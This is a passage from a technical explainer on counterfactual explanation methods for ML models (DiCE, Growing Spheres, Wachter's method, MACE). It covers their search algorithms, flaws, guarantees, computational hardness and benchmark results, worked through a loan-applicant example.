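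Mothilal and colleagues propose filtering out such counterfactuals after the search. The user supplies pairs of features and the direction in which one affects the other, and DiCE discards any counterfactual that conflicts with them. This is simple, but it only covers relationships that someone has thought to list, and the rule on degrees still allows a doctorate after one year. Filtering also leaves fewer counterfactuals, so if it removes a third of them, the user has to request more at the start. They acknowledge that building the rules into the search would be more efficient.

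### A hospital model with 222 features

Requesting more options is harder on larger problems. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also ran DiCE on a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It uses 222 features, of which 200 are yes-or-no entries for complaints such as chest pain. They tried five values of k on 200 patients, with the usual weights:

| k | Unique and valid counterfactuals | Patients for whom all k were unique and valid |
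|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 198 of 200 |
| 2 | 92% | 187 |
| 4 | 86% | 134 |
| 6 | 72% | 65 |
| 8 | 68% | 53 |

On Adult-Income, LendingClub and German-Credit, the same software's validity stayed between 96% and 100% for every k. The near-perfect validity in the original experiments therefore seems to depend partly on the datasets, which had at most 20 features. DiCE still finds a single counterfactual for almost every patient, but at k = 8 it finds on average only between five and six of the eight requested.

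Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues conclude that varied counterfactuals are harder to find in this data, but they don't isolate the cause. Rounding may contribute. DiCE calculates the determinant while the category columns can still take fractional values, so two counterfactuals that differ only in fractions count as distinct during the search but become duplicates when the values are rounded at the end.

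### Searches without gradients

Decision trees and random forests, which are common in lending, have no useful gradients because their output changes in jumps. The DiCE software has since gained three search methods that need only the model's outputs and have little in common with the original method: random sampling, a genetic algorithm and a KD-tree.

Random sampling is the simplest. According to InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random*, it works like this:

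1. Draw 1,000 random values for every feature that may change. For a continuous feature, any value in the permitted range is equally likely.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the input.
3. In each copy, pick one feature at random and replace its value with one of the random values.
4. Run the model on all the copies and save those that get the desired decision, leaving out duplicates.
5. Change another randomly chosen feature in each copy, keeping the earlier changes, and test again. Do this for at least two rounds, and stop when there are k counterfactuals or when there have been as many rounds as features that may change.
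6. If there are more than k, choose k of them at random.

Finally, the software returns continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, as in the gradient version. Starting with one or two changes keeps the counterfactuals fairly sparse, but no step compares their distances from the input or from each other. The code for random sampling therefore doesn't optimise a loss based on proximity, although InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* says that all three gradient-free searches do.

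Suppose salaries in the lender's data range from $40,000 to $300,000. If random sampling gets the loan applicant approved by changing only her salary, the new salary is equally likely to be anywhere from $100,000 to $300,000. The average raise is then $125,000, five times what she needs. The restoring step won't reduce the raise, because it only applies to changes no larger than the MAD of $20,000.

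The KD-tree search selects counterfactuals from the training data rather than generating new ones. A KD-tree is an index for quickly finding the nearest points in a dataset. The software builds one from the training cases that the model puts in the desired class, then looks up those nearest to the input. The search needs the full training data, which a lender may not want to share, and has no term that makes the results differ from one another.

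The genetic algorithm is the closest of the three to the original idea. It keeps a population of candidates, combines features from different candidates, makes random changes and carries the best forward to the next round. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base* lists proximity and diversity weights that apply to the genetic and gradient searches but not to random sampling or the KD-tree. However, the general function in that code accepts these weights without passing them on to the search, so tuning them there may have no effect.

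### Which search a paper means by "DiCE"

In InterpretML's current code, DiCE uses random sampling unless the user chooses another method, and it allows the gradient search only for neural networks. According to the project page of an earlier release, DiCE then used the loss-based search by default, and all its methods required a differentiable model.

Results reported for "DiCE" may therefore come from the search with the determinant or from a random sampler that doesn't measure diversity. If the model consists of decision trees, the software can't have used gradients. For a neural network, the reader has to look for the method setting or the paper's code.

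DiCE's gradient-based and gradient-free searches are easily confused. For example, *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, by Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), describes DiCE as a gradient-based method, but its experiments explain a model built with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The results presumably came from one of the gradient-free searches.

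The extension it proposes, DiCE_f, addresses a weakness in how DiCE measures distance. DiCE treats flights of 610 and 640 miles as different, though a traveller might call both "short". DiCE_f defines each feature's scale using the user's own words. Values within a word's core range share the same position on the scale, and the position changes only in the transition to the next word. A change that the user wouldn't notice therefore counts as no change.

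Bensalem and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts flight delays, requesting five counterfactuals per flight. With ordinary DiCE, only 30.8% of the counterfactuals consisted entirely of changes that would alter the user's description. Nearly all the rest mixed noticeable and unnoticeable changes, so a user could easily misjudge what had reversed the prediction. With DiCE_f the figure was 100%, which follows from its design. Both methods changed a median of five features. If ordinary DiCE was running as a random sampler here, the 30.8% is weak evidence about the loss that Mothilal and colleagues designed, although that loss also has no term for what a user would notice.

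## How Growing Spheres samples outwards until the decision changes

Growing Spheres needs less information than Wachter's method or DiCE's gradient search. Laugel and colleagues assume that the person who wants an explanation has no gradients, no training data and no description of the model. She has one input and can run the model on as many changed versions of it as she likes. Laugel (2018) points out in *Instance-based Method for Post-hoc Interpretability* that the model returns only a class, with no confidence score. A refused applicant therefore can't tell whether a change has brought her closer to approval.

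Their example is a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool without knowing what kind of model it contains or which patients' records the developers trained it on. Laugel adds a legal reason for working this way: disclosing too much about the inside of an automated system may reveal protected information.

The doctor has to know which features the tool uses and what they mean. The 2017 paper also assumes that all features are on the same scale, which takes some outside knowledge. Someone without data can't calculate a median absolute deviation, so she would need another source for each feature's range, such as the limits on an application form.

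### A cost with two parts

Laugel and colleagues look for the counterfactual e that minimises this cost:

c(x, e) = ‖x − e‖₂ + γ‖x − e‖₀

The first term is the L2 distance from the input x. The second is the number of changed features (the L0 count) multiplied by a weight γ.

This cost function is hard to minimise directly. The second term jumps by γ as soon as a feature changes, so it has no slope to follow, and the location of the model's decision boundary is unknown. Laugel and colleagues therefore handle the two terms in separate stages. They first look for a nearby counterfactual, regardless of how many features it changes, and then undo as many of those changes as they can. They call this a heuristic, and it only approximates the lowest-cost counterfactual.

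### Stage one: searching shell by shell

The first stage has two settings, a radius η and a number of points n:

1. Sample n points in a ball of radius η around the input, and run the model on all of them.
2. If any point gets the other decision, halve η and sample again. Repeat until none does.
3. Sample n points in the shell between η and 2η, then in the shell between 2η and 3η, and so on, until at least one point gets the other decision.
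4. Keep the closest such point.

If the first ball contains a counterfactual, the decision boundary is close, but the sample may have missed the nearest part of it, so Growing Spheres halves the radius η. This also makes the later shells thinner, since η is their thickness.

Suppose the lender's form accepts salaries up to $200,000 and bank balances up to $100,000. Dividing by these limits puts both features on a scale from 0 to 1, so a $10,000 raise and $5,000 more in the bank are each a change of 0.05. The nearest point on the decision boundary is 0.046 from the applicant, which means about $3,450 more in salary and $4,310 more in the bank. With η = 0.02, the first ball and the shell from 0.02 to 0.04 contain no approvals. The shell from 0.04 to 0.06 crosses the boundary, and with enough sampled points, the closest approval will be only slightly more than 0.046 away.

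The search can take millions of queries. Laugel and colleagues set η to 0.001 and n to 10,000 in their experiments. With those settings, the search takes 47 rounds, or 470,000 queries, for the loan applicant, even though she is close to approval. At a distance of 1, it would take about 10 million. A lender could easily run that many queries on its own model, but it probably wouldn't let an applicant do so.

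### Stage two: undoing the smallest changes

The point from the first stage usually differs from the input in every feature, because the search moves in random directions. The second stage takes the feature with the smallest remaining change, restores its original value and runs the model again. It repeats this until the decision flips back, then returns the last point that still had the desired decision.

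The loan example shows this if we add a feature that the model ignores, years at the current address, which ranges from 0 to 50. The scaled changes are in brackets.

| | Salary | Balance | Years at address | Score above threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of stage one | +$4,000 (0.020) | +$4,300 (0.043) | +0.5 (0.010) | 500 | Approved |
| Restore years | +$4,000 | +$4,300 | – | 500 | Approved |
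| Restore salary | – | +$4,300 | – | −3,500 | Refused |

Growing Spheres returns the middle row, which drops the irrelevant change but still leaves the applicant two things to change. She could also have got the loan just by having $5,000 more in the bank, though that counterfactual is slightly farther from the input (0.050 instead of 0.047). The second stage can't find it, because it only restores features to their original values and never increases a change that remains.

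Under Laugel and colleagues' cost function, the single change is much better. With γ = 1, as in their experiments, it has a value of 1.05, compared with 2.05 for the result in the middle row. Raising γ wouldn't lead the algorithm to the single change, because neither stage uses γ. Each successful restoration lowers the value whatever γ is, but the search never accepts a longer distance in exchange for fewer changed features.

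More careful sampling can make the explanation less sparse. If the first stage had ended at $2,000 more salary and $5,100 more in the bank, the second would have returned the salary to its original value and kept only the extra savings, because that balance is high enough on its own. That point is farther away, at 0.052, but a search that gets as close as possible to the nearest boundary point always leaves this applicant with both changes. With many features, the first stage tends to end much farther from the input, and many of the changes don't help change the decision, so the second stage has more to remove.

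Laugel and colleagues restore the smallest changes first because they expect these to matter least near the boundary. This is a guess, and the search stops the first time it is wrong. If the point from stage one had 1.5 more years at the address (0.030) instead of half a year, salary would be the smallest change. Restoring it would undo the approval, so the search would stop with the years still in the explanation, although they have no effect on the model's decision. Trying the remaining features too would fix this and would take one query each.

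Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) used *CARLA*, a software library for comparing counterfactual generators, to count unneeded changes. They restored each feature to its original value on its own and checked whether the new decision held. On a credit dataset with 11 features, the counterfactuals that Growing Spheres found for a neural network contained 6.6 unneeded changes on average. Their description of Growing Spheres covers the sampling but doesn't mention a second stage, so this figure may count the unneeded changes present after the first stage rather than those that remain after the second.

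### The missing shell in the 2017 algorithm

The steps above follow the written description of the first stage, but the pseudocode in the 2017 paper differs slightly. It sets the inner and outer radius to η and 2η, then moves both outwards before sampling, so it starts with the shell from 2η to 3η and never searches the one from η to 2η.

Missing the shell between η and 2η is worst just after the search has halved the radius from 2η to η. The search found counterfactuals in the larger ball but none in the smaller one, so the boundary most likely lies in that shell. For the loan applicant, a search that starts at η = 0.08 finds approvals, halves the radius to 0.04 and finds none. It then skips to the shell from 0.08 to 0.12. It might recommend having $8,000 more in the bank when $5,000 would be enough.

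The 2018 conference version, *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues), gives the steps in the right order, sampling before moving outwards. The mistake can hardly have affected the experiments in the 2017 paper, even if their code contained it. They used an η of 0.001 or less, so skipping one shell adds at most about 0.001 to the distance. The mistake matters more to anyone who implements the 2017 pseudocode with a larger η.

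### Why the points are not evenly spread

Laugel and colleagues state in both versions that the points are uniformly distributed over each shell, meaning that equal volumes get equal numbers of points on average. They generate each point by drawing a direction and then a distance from the input, with all directions and all distances between the inner and outer radius equally likely. This doesn't give a uniform distribution, because a shell has more volume towards its outer edge.

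With d features, the volume within a distance r grows in proportion to r to the power d. Drawing the distance uniformly puts 50% of the points in the inner half of a shell's thickness. The share of the volume there is smaller:

| Shell | Inner half's share of volume, 2 features | Inner half's share of volume, 58 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to η | 25% | practically 0% |
| η to 2η | 42% | 0.000006% |
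| 100η to 101η | 49.9% | 43% |

The difference is small in a shell that is thin compared with its radius, but very large in the first ball and the first few shells when there are many features. To get a uniform distribution with d features, one can draw u uniformly between the inner and outer radii, each raised to the power d, and use the d-th root of u as the distance.

The error probably helps the search. In a uniform sample with 58 features, 99.8% of the points in the first ball would be in the outer tenth of its radius, so the check for very close counterfactuals would test almost no points near the input. Drawing the distance uniformly puts half the points within η/2. The claim of uniformity is still misleading for anyone who uses a region's share of the volume to calculate how likely the search is to miss it, as with a small isolated region of the other class.

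### Explaining which articles become popular

For their first experiment, Laugel and colleagues used 39,644 articles from the news website Mashable, each described by 58 numerical features such as the length of the title and the popularity of the keywords. A random forest predicted whether an article had more than 1,400 shares, with a moderate AUC of 0.70 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

A classifier predicted that one article, "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders", would be unpopular. Growing Spheres altered two features to change the prediction. The least-shared Mashable article that the article referred to would need 2,016 more shares, and a measure of how widely other articles with the same keywords as this one were shared would need to rise by 913. A journalist could make the first change by referring to a more popular article instead.

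Across the 11,893 test articles, 80% of the explanations changed nine features or fewer, and none changed more than 17. The random forest may have made it easier to keep the number of changed features low, because its output changes in jumps and the second stage can undo many small changes without affecting that output.

The sparsity figures vary between reports. In the published version, Laugel and colleagues report that 80% of explanations changed ten features or fewer, with a maximum of 20, and they don't explain the difference. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) also got different sparsity figures in *Recourse Bench* when they tried to reproduce the original results.

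One of the examples also changed between the two versions. For an article about unpaid internships that the model predicted to be popular, the 2017 paper lists a reduction of 3,557 shares for the least-shared reference and 911 for the keywords. The published version gives the same two reductions for an article about businesses that accept bitcoin, so the example is probably mislabelled in one of the two papers.

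### Turning an 8 into a 9

In the second experiment, a support vector machine learned to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with an AUC of 0.98. This classifier here draws a smooth curved boundary between the two classes. The images were 28 by 28 pixels, and each of the 784 pixels was a feature. Laugel and colleagues expected the explanations to concentrate on the bottom left, since closing the lower loop of a 9 makes it an 8.

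No explanation for the 3,528 test images changed more than 62 pixels, or 7.9% of the image. Many of the changed pixels were at the bottom left, as expected, but others were in places that made little sense, such as the top right corner. The results also didn't look like proper digits. In the published version, Laugel and colleagues say that a person would probably still recognise the original digits with some noise added, because the pixels at the bottom left don't form a line and aren't dark enough.

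Laugel et al. don't see these odd pixel changes as a flaw in Growing Spheres, because the method is meant only to describe the classifier. If altering a few scattered pixels is enough to change the prediction from 8 to 9, the classifier hasn't learned what makes a digit recognisable to people, which is useful to know. They suggest that the odd pixels could indicate an inaccurate decision boundary, and they don't claim that the changes reveal causes.

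The images show that the classifier accepts a noisy 8 as a 9, but they are weaker evidence that it relies on any particular pixel. The first stage moves every pixel by a random amount, and the second keeps the largest changes once a restoration fails. A pixel in the top right corner may therefore be in the explanation only because the random draw moved it a long way, like the 1.5 years at the applicant's address. Restoring each of the remaining pixels on its own would help to show which ones the classifier relies on.

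### Keeping some features fixed

At the end of the 2017 paper, Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that explanations using certain features may be useless to some users. For example, a business analyst whose model predicts whether a customer will buy something would want an explanation based on features she can influence. They therefore propose barring the search from certain features or areas. Laugel's slides give the number of adverts sent as a feature the analyst might want to explore, rather than the customer's age.

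Leaving out a feature is simple, because the search can sample only the remaining dimensions. If the loan applicant can't get a raise and leaves out her salary, only a higher balance can get her approved. With fine enough sampling, Growing Spheres then finds that she needs to save slightly more than $5,000, the single change it missed when salary could also vary.

Later implementations added ways to handle immutable features. In CARLA, Pawelczyk and colleagues exclude these features from the search and randomly set yes-or-no features to 0 or 1. They increase the radius in steps of 0.02. They found that smaller steps took longer and gave similar results, while larger steps gave worse results. Another library, relax, includes a version called *Growing Sphere*, whose documentation lists one function for immutable features and another for drawing categories at random. By default, this version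 samples 1,000 points per step and takes up to 100 steps of 0.05.

The function in relax that draws random categories takes the number of categories in each feature, but not the person's own categories or the current radius. A candidate from the first shell can therefore have almost the same income and age as the input but a different occupation, education and marital status. With one-hot encoding, changing a single category moves a point a straight-line distance of 1.41, as far as 28 default steps. The first counterfactual the search finds may be much farther from the input than the shell it came from.

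## What each search can guarantee

A counterfactual generator may return nothing, return a point that doesn't get the desired decision, miss a nearer counterfactual or break a stated limit, such as a fixed age. A point that doesn't get the desired decision is easy to catch by running the model on it again. Proving that a counterfactual is the nearest is much harder, because it requires ruling out every closer point. Of the three methods, only Wachter's can guarantee the nearest counterfactual, and only for simple models.

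### When raising λ is enough

Suppose that in each round, as it raises λ, Wachter's method finds the x′ with the lowest loss anywhere, and let x* be the nearest counterfactual. Since f(x*) = y′, the loss at x* is just its distance, and the loss at x′ can't be higher:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x*)

Neither term on the left can be negative, so x′ is never farther from the input than x*, and the squared gap between the score of x′ and the target is at most d(x, x*)/λ. Raising λ therefore shrinks this gap toward zero, and the search approaches the nearest counterfactual.

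The argument depends on each round finding the lowest loss. With a linear score and continuous features, gradient descent can find it, because the squared gap and the distance are both bowl-shaped, and so is their sum. No search is necessary in this case, however. In *DASH*, which presents a newer generator, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) prove a formula for the nearest point, whose distance is the missing score divided by the steepness of the model. The steepness is the size of the steepest feature's slope under L1, and the square root of the sum of the squared slopes under L2.

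For the loan applicant, the slopes are 20,000 points per MAD of salary and 15,000 per MAD of balance. The formula gives 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25 under L1, which is the distance of the raise, and 25,000 / √(20,000² + 15,000²) = 1 under L2, which is the distance of the mixture of salary and savings.

Yes-or-no features complicate the search even for a linear model, because gradient descent moves through fractional values that these features can't take. Wachter and colleagues handled this for race alone by running a separate search for each value. With ten yes-or-no features, covering every combination would take 1,024 searches.

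### How the descent gets stuck

In a nonlinear model, the gradient of Wachter's penalty term with respect to each feature is 2λ(f(x′) − y′) times the slope of the score in that feature. Where the score is nearly flat, this gradient is small, and the distance term can keep the search at the original input.

For an applicant who is 100,000 points short, a model that outputs the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s/10,000)) for a score of s gives a probability of 0.00005. At λ = 100 and a target of 0.5, her unchanged application has a loss of 25, and a $100,000 raise would reduce it to 5. But gradient descent from her application does not move, because the first $1,000 adds 0.05 to the distance and hardly changes the probability. It moves only when λ exceeds about 11,000.

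Where a model's output is exactly flat, as it is between the jumps of a decision tree, no λ is large enough to move a gradient-based search toward the target. ReLU units output zero for any negative input, so networks built from them can also have flat regions.

If the model's score surface is curved, the search can stop at a local peak below the threshold. Suppose an applicant can change only her salary, and her score peaks 5,000 points below the threshold at a raise of $20,000, then falls before rising to the threshold at $60,000. The descent stops near $20,000. The slope at the peak is zero, so a higher λ only moves the stopping point closer to the peak. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) makes the same point about neural networks, where some local minima don't produce the desired prediction.

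Random restarts make a search more likely to succeed but don't guarantee it. If one starting point in ten leads to a valid counterfactual, ten restarts will all fail about 35% of the time. A search that stays stuck never gets close enough to the target to stop, so it runs indefinitely unless the programmer sets a limit. A failed search doesn't prove that the applicant has no counterfactual.

### Why DiCE may return invalid points

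DiCE's gradient search has these problems and two more. The first is that its joint loss is non-convex even for a linear model. In the best pair for the loan applicant, one counterfactual was a $35,000 raise and the other was $7,000 more in the bank, with a loss of −0.38. Swapping the two gives the same loss. Halfway between these two orderings, both counterfactuals are a $17,500 raise with $3,500 more in the bank. Because they are identical, the determinant is zero and the loss is 0.51. A convex loss can't be higher halfway between two points than at both of them.

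The second problem is that DiCE doesn't raise the weight on the decision as Wachter's method does. If the model's output changes slowly, an invalid point can have the lowest loss. Suppose the lender's logit is the score divided by 100,000, and the applicant asks for one counterfactual. Her unchanged application has a hinge loss of 1.25 and a distance of 0. The $25,000 raise lowers the hinge loss to 1 but adds 0.31 for distance, for a total of 1.31, so a perfect optimiser would return the refused application.

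Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that DiCE's search may not find all k valid counterfactuals requested, which they attribute to the non-convex loss. It may have found only some of them, or none, when it reaches its limit of 5,000 steps.

### What Growing Spheres can miss

Every point that Growing Spheres returns is valid, because the search has already run the model on it. It samples points at random, so it isn't guaranteed to find a valid point, or to find one close to the original input.

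If points are spread evenly over a shell, each draw lands in the other class with probability p, the share of the shell that class fills, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000 and the 10,000 draws that Laugel and colleagues used, the chance of missing is 37%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 46,000 draws. If the region extends over three such shells, the search misses it in all three about 5% of the time. Growing Spheres then moves outwards and doesn't return to the earlier shells. If the model puts every point in the same class, the search never stops, because the published algorithm has no maximum radius.

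Random sampling is more likely to miss the other class when there are many features, even if that class fills half the space. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at distance r* from the input in d dimensions, and a point is drawn at distance r from the input in a random direction. Let u₁ be the component of the unit vector in that direction that points straight towards the boundary. The point crosses the boundary if r × u₁ ≥ r*, which means u₁ ≥ r*/r.

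A one-unit step has d components whose squares add up to 1, so each squared component averages 1/d. For large d, u₁ is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. This gives:

chance of crossing at radius r ≈ 1 − Φ(√d × r*/r)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With 10,000 draws at one radius, a hit becomes likely when this chance is about 1/10,000, which requires √d × r*/r to be about 3.7. The radius is then about 2.7r* for 100 features and about 7.5r* for the 784 pixels of the digit images. Most random directions in a high-dimensional space run almost parallel to the boundary, so a step has to be long to cross it.

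The real search reduces the overshoot by making 10,000 new draws in every shell. With 100 features, r* = 1 and shells 0.001 thick, the first hit will probably come at a little over 2r*, after more than 20 million queries. Getting much closer is impractical, because at 1.5r* fewer than one draw in ten billion crosses the boundary.

### Restoring features in the wrong order

By restoring the smallest changes first, Growing Spheres can undo the one change that would have been enough. Suppose the first stage has overshot, and three changes are left for an applicant who needs 25,000 points:

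| Change | Scaled size | Points |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more in the bank | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| $14,000 more salary | 0.07 | 14,000 |
| 6 more years in the job | 0.12 | 12,000 |

The balance has the smallest change, so the search restores it first. The other two changes are worth 26,000 points, so the decision holds. Restoring the salary as well would leave only 12,000 points, so the search stops and returns two changes. Changing the savings alone would have been enough, at about a third of the distance. A search might have to test every subset of the changes to be sure of finding the sparsest combination, and 20 changes have about a million subsets.

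### Staying within limits

All three methods can keep a feature fixed by leaving it out of the search. They can also keep a continuous feature within a range by moving any value outside the range to the nearest permitted one. If a feature may only increase, the person's current value is the minimum of that range.

Categorical features are harder to handle than numeric ones. DiCE rounds them at the end of its search, which can undo the change in the decision. Growing Spheres was designed for numbers, and Pal and colleagues' version often returned impossible combinations of values in the category columns. As a result, it broke a limit in more than half the cases on the Adult income data, although it changed every decision.

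None of the three searches, as published, can enforce a rule that connects features, such as a minimum number of years for a degree. DiCE can only discard results that break such a rule after the search.

### Searching with proofs

Exact methods can guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual, but they need a full description of the model. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, MACE, which translates the model, the distance and the constraints on the counterfactual into logical formulas. A solver then either finds a counterfactual within a distance δ or proves that none exists within that distance.

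MACE narrows down the distance by binary search:

1. Scale distances so that they run from 0 to 1, and start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Ask the solver for a counterfactual within the midpoint of the two bounds.
3. If it finds one, keep it and lower the upper bound to the midpoint. If it proves that none exists, raise the lower bound to the midpoint.
4. Stop when the bounds are within ε of each other.

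The result is at most ε farther from the input than the nearest counterfactual. Each call to the solver halves the interval, so 10 calls are enough for ε = 0.001 and 17 for ε = 0.00001.

For the loan applicant, suppose the distance is the average of the changes in salary and balance, with the salary change divided by $200,000 and the balance change by $100,000. With ten calls, the search proves that no change smaller than the equivalent of $4,883 in balance would get her the loan, and it finds a counterfactual equivalent to at most $5,078. The true minimum, $5,000, lies between these bounds.

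The solver takes limits, such as "age stays the same", as extra formulas. If it finds nothing at the largest possible distance, it has proved that the person has no counterfactual within those limits. None of the three generators can prove this. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, an exact solver did so for four of the cases.

The drawback is the running time. With ε = 0.001, MACE took between 0.3 and 11 seconds on average for logistic regression, and between 9 and 69 seconds for random forests. For a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each, the averages ranged from 79 seconds to nine and a half hours, depending on the dataset and distance. The upper figure comes from the paper's table, but its text gives a maximum of three hours. Each ReLU unit adds an either-or condition to the formula, so the network's 20 units can produce up to about a million combinations.

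Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced the logical formulas with mixed-integer programming, which optimises over whole-number and continuous variables. They reported running times comparable to those of gradient-based methods. Pal and colleagues later tried this approach on larger networks, with 64 units per layer and a 60-second time limit. It proved the smallest L1 distance to a counterfactual in 94.5% of cases for networks with two layers, but in only 31.5% for those with eight.

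Exact methods for tree ensembles have advanced further. A tree compares each feature with a finite set of thresholds, so the model can't distinguish two values that lie between the same thresholds. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches over intervals instead of individual values. For random forests of 100 trees whose votes carry numerical scores, its solver took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset, to find the nearest counterfactual and prove that it was the nearest. MACE was much slower. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) proves that another search, over regions formed by such intervals, also finds the nearest counterfactual. This search rules out a group of regions only if none of them can be closer than the best counterfactual found so far.

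### How far the generators are from the nearest point

Proven distances also make it possible to measure how close the heuristic searches get. Pal and colleagues compared them on 1,071 cases for which a solver had proved the smallest L1 distance:

| | Valid and at the smallest distance | Median distance of valid results, relative to the smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 73.2% | 1.00 | 87 |
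| DiCE | 0.8% | 1.70 | 521 |
| Growing Spheres | 13.6% | 1.18 | 28 |

Wachter's method, with ten restarts, usually finds the nearest counterfactual, but it can return one 87 times as far away. DiCE's low figure is to be expected, because its hinge loss pushes points past the decision boundary. For Growing Spheres, the median ratio was 1.08 on a credit dataset with five changeable features and 1.45 on one with 23, which fits the calculation about dimensions. Pal and colleagues wrote their own versions of all three methods and adapted Growing Spheres to L1. The cases are also probably easier than average, because a solver could finish them within a minute.

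Their own generator, DASH, reached the smallest distance in 94.7% of these cases but did not prove that it was the smallest, so a search can do very well in practice and still offer no guarantee.

### Why exact search is slow

Finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for many models, so no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the model's size unless P = NP, which most researchers think is false. For tree ensembles, *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* cites two proofs, each of which reduces a known hard problem to a counterfactual search. The problem is also NP-hard for ReLU networks. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) lists linear classifiers and single decision trees among the easy cases. For a single tree, a program can find the nearest point in each leaf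 and compare them.

Finding even an approximately nearest counterfactual is hard in the worst case. For Wachter's loss with binary features, Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. The result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models.

The proofs start from 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle that can be encoded in a neural network. The network's input features are the puzzle's yes-or-no variables, and it has one hidden unit for each rule, which outputs 1 when an input breaks that rule. The network approves only inputs that break no rules, so finding any approved input means solving the puzzle. Accepting counterfactuals much farther away than the nearest one therefore doesn't make the search easier.

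These results concern worst cases, and Khouna and colleagues' running times show that many real models are easier. The approximation proofs don't cover continuous features, for which Artelt and colleagues consider the question largely open. The difficulty can also depend on the choice of distance. For nearest-neighbour models with continuous features, the exact problem is hard under L1 but solvable in polynomial time under L2.

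Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to settle for a useful counterfactual instead of the best one. Khouna and colleagues object to heuristics because their errors can be uneven, with one person given nearly the smallest change and another told to do far more than necessary. The factor of 87 for Wachter's method supports this concern. A lender has little reason to accept that risk for tree ensembles of ordinary size, where an exact answer takes seconds, but it may have no choice for deep networks.

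### The guarantees side by side

The table assumes that the searches run as published. "DiCE" means the gradient search.

| | Wachter's method | DiCE | Growing Spheres | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns something? | No, the search may never get close enough to the target | Yes, but possibly fewer than k valid results | No, it can miss small regions and run forever | Yes, if a counterfactual exists and the solver has enough time |
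| Valid? | Not always, it can stop just short of the boundary | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest? | In the limit, for a linear score with continuous features | No | Only with some probability, which falls as features are added | Within ε |
| Respects limits? | Fixed features and ranges | Fixed features and ranges | Fixed features, and ranges if the programmer adds them | Any limit that a formula can express |
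| Access needed | Gradients, and training data for the MADs | Gradients, and training data for the MADs and ranges | Very many queries that return only a class, and feature ranges | The full model and feature ranges |

Even an exact search finds the nearest counterfactual only under the chosen distance, so correct proofs under different distances can give different answers. For the loan applicant, an exact solver using the MAD-weighted L1 distance would return the $25,000 raise. MACE instead divides each feature's change by that feature's range, and with ranges of $200,000 for income and $100,000 for savings, it would return $5,000 more in savings.

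Two counterfactuals can also be equally near, as the raise and the savings are when the balance MAD is $4,000. A solver that returns only one point then omits the other. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) avoids this by treating all the nearest points as the explanation, with distance measured by the number of changed features. It also proposes explanations that guarantee the desired decision throughout a region, so a person doesn't have to match a single point exactly.

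## The three generators measured on the same data

A generator without guarantees may still work well on ordinary data. Running all three on the same cases and models tests whether it does.

Pawelczyk and colleagues built CARLA, the first widely used benchmark for counterfactual generators, in 2021. They compared 11 generators on Adult (census income data), COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit (records of 150,000 borrowers). For each dataset they trained a linear model (logistic regression) and a small neural network.

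No generator was best on every measure. DiCE and Growing Spheres had a 100% success rate throughout. Wachter's method matched them on the linear models, but on the neural networks it succeeded for only 50% of inputs on Adult and 66% on COMPAS. Growing Spheres was the fastest, at about 0.01 seconds per input, and DiCE was among the generators that changed the fewest features. CARLA's version of Wachter's method could not hold features such as age fixed, so it had fewer constraints than the other two.

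Where Wachter's method always succeeded, it took 0.03 seconds or less. It averaged 15.7 seconds on the Adult network, where half the searches failed, and 10.9 seconds on the COMPAS network, where a third failed. Both averages work out at a little over 30 seconds per failure, so the program probably stopped each failed search after about half a minute. This is consistent with searches that had got stuck and would otherwise have run indefinitely.

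CARLA barely tested DiCE's main idea, which is to generate diverse counterfactuals. Pawelczyk and colleagues requested one counterfactual per input, and the determinant DiCE uses to measure diversity is always 1 for a single counterfactual, so the diversity term had no effect. They describe DiCE as gradient-based, but it took only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per input, which is quick for a gradient search of up to 5,000 steps, so they may have run the software's random sampler instead.

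### Recourse Bench

Ahmed and colleagues published a larger comparison of 27 generators on four datasets in June 2026. They used Adult, COMPAS, Credit (default risk) and Boston Housing (house prices, converted to a yes-or-no prediction). From each test set they sampled up to 50 cases with an unfavourable prediction. They ran the generators with the settings from the original papers or official code.

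The results are for a neural network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. Ahmed and colleagues measure plausibility by the average distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest cases in the training data, so lower values are better. The times are totals for all the inputs.

| Dataset | Generator | Validity | Features changed | L2 distance | Distance to training data | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
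| COMPAS | Wachter's method | 0.74 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 40 |
| | DiCE | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 255 |
| | Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
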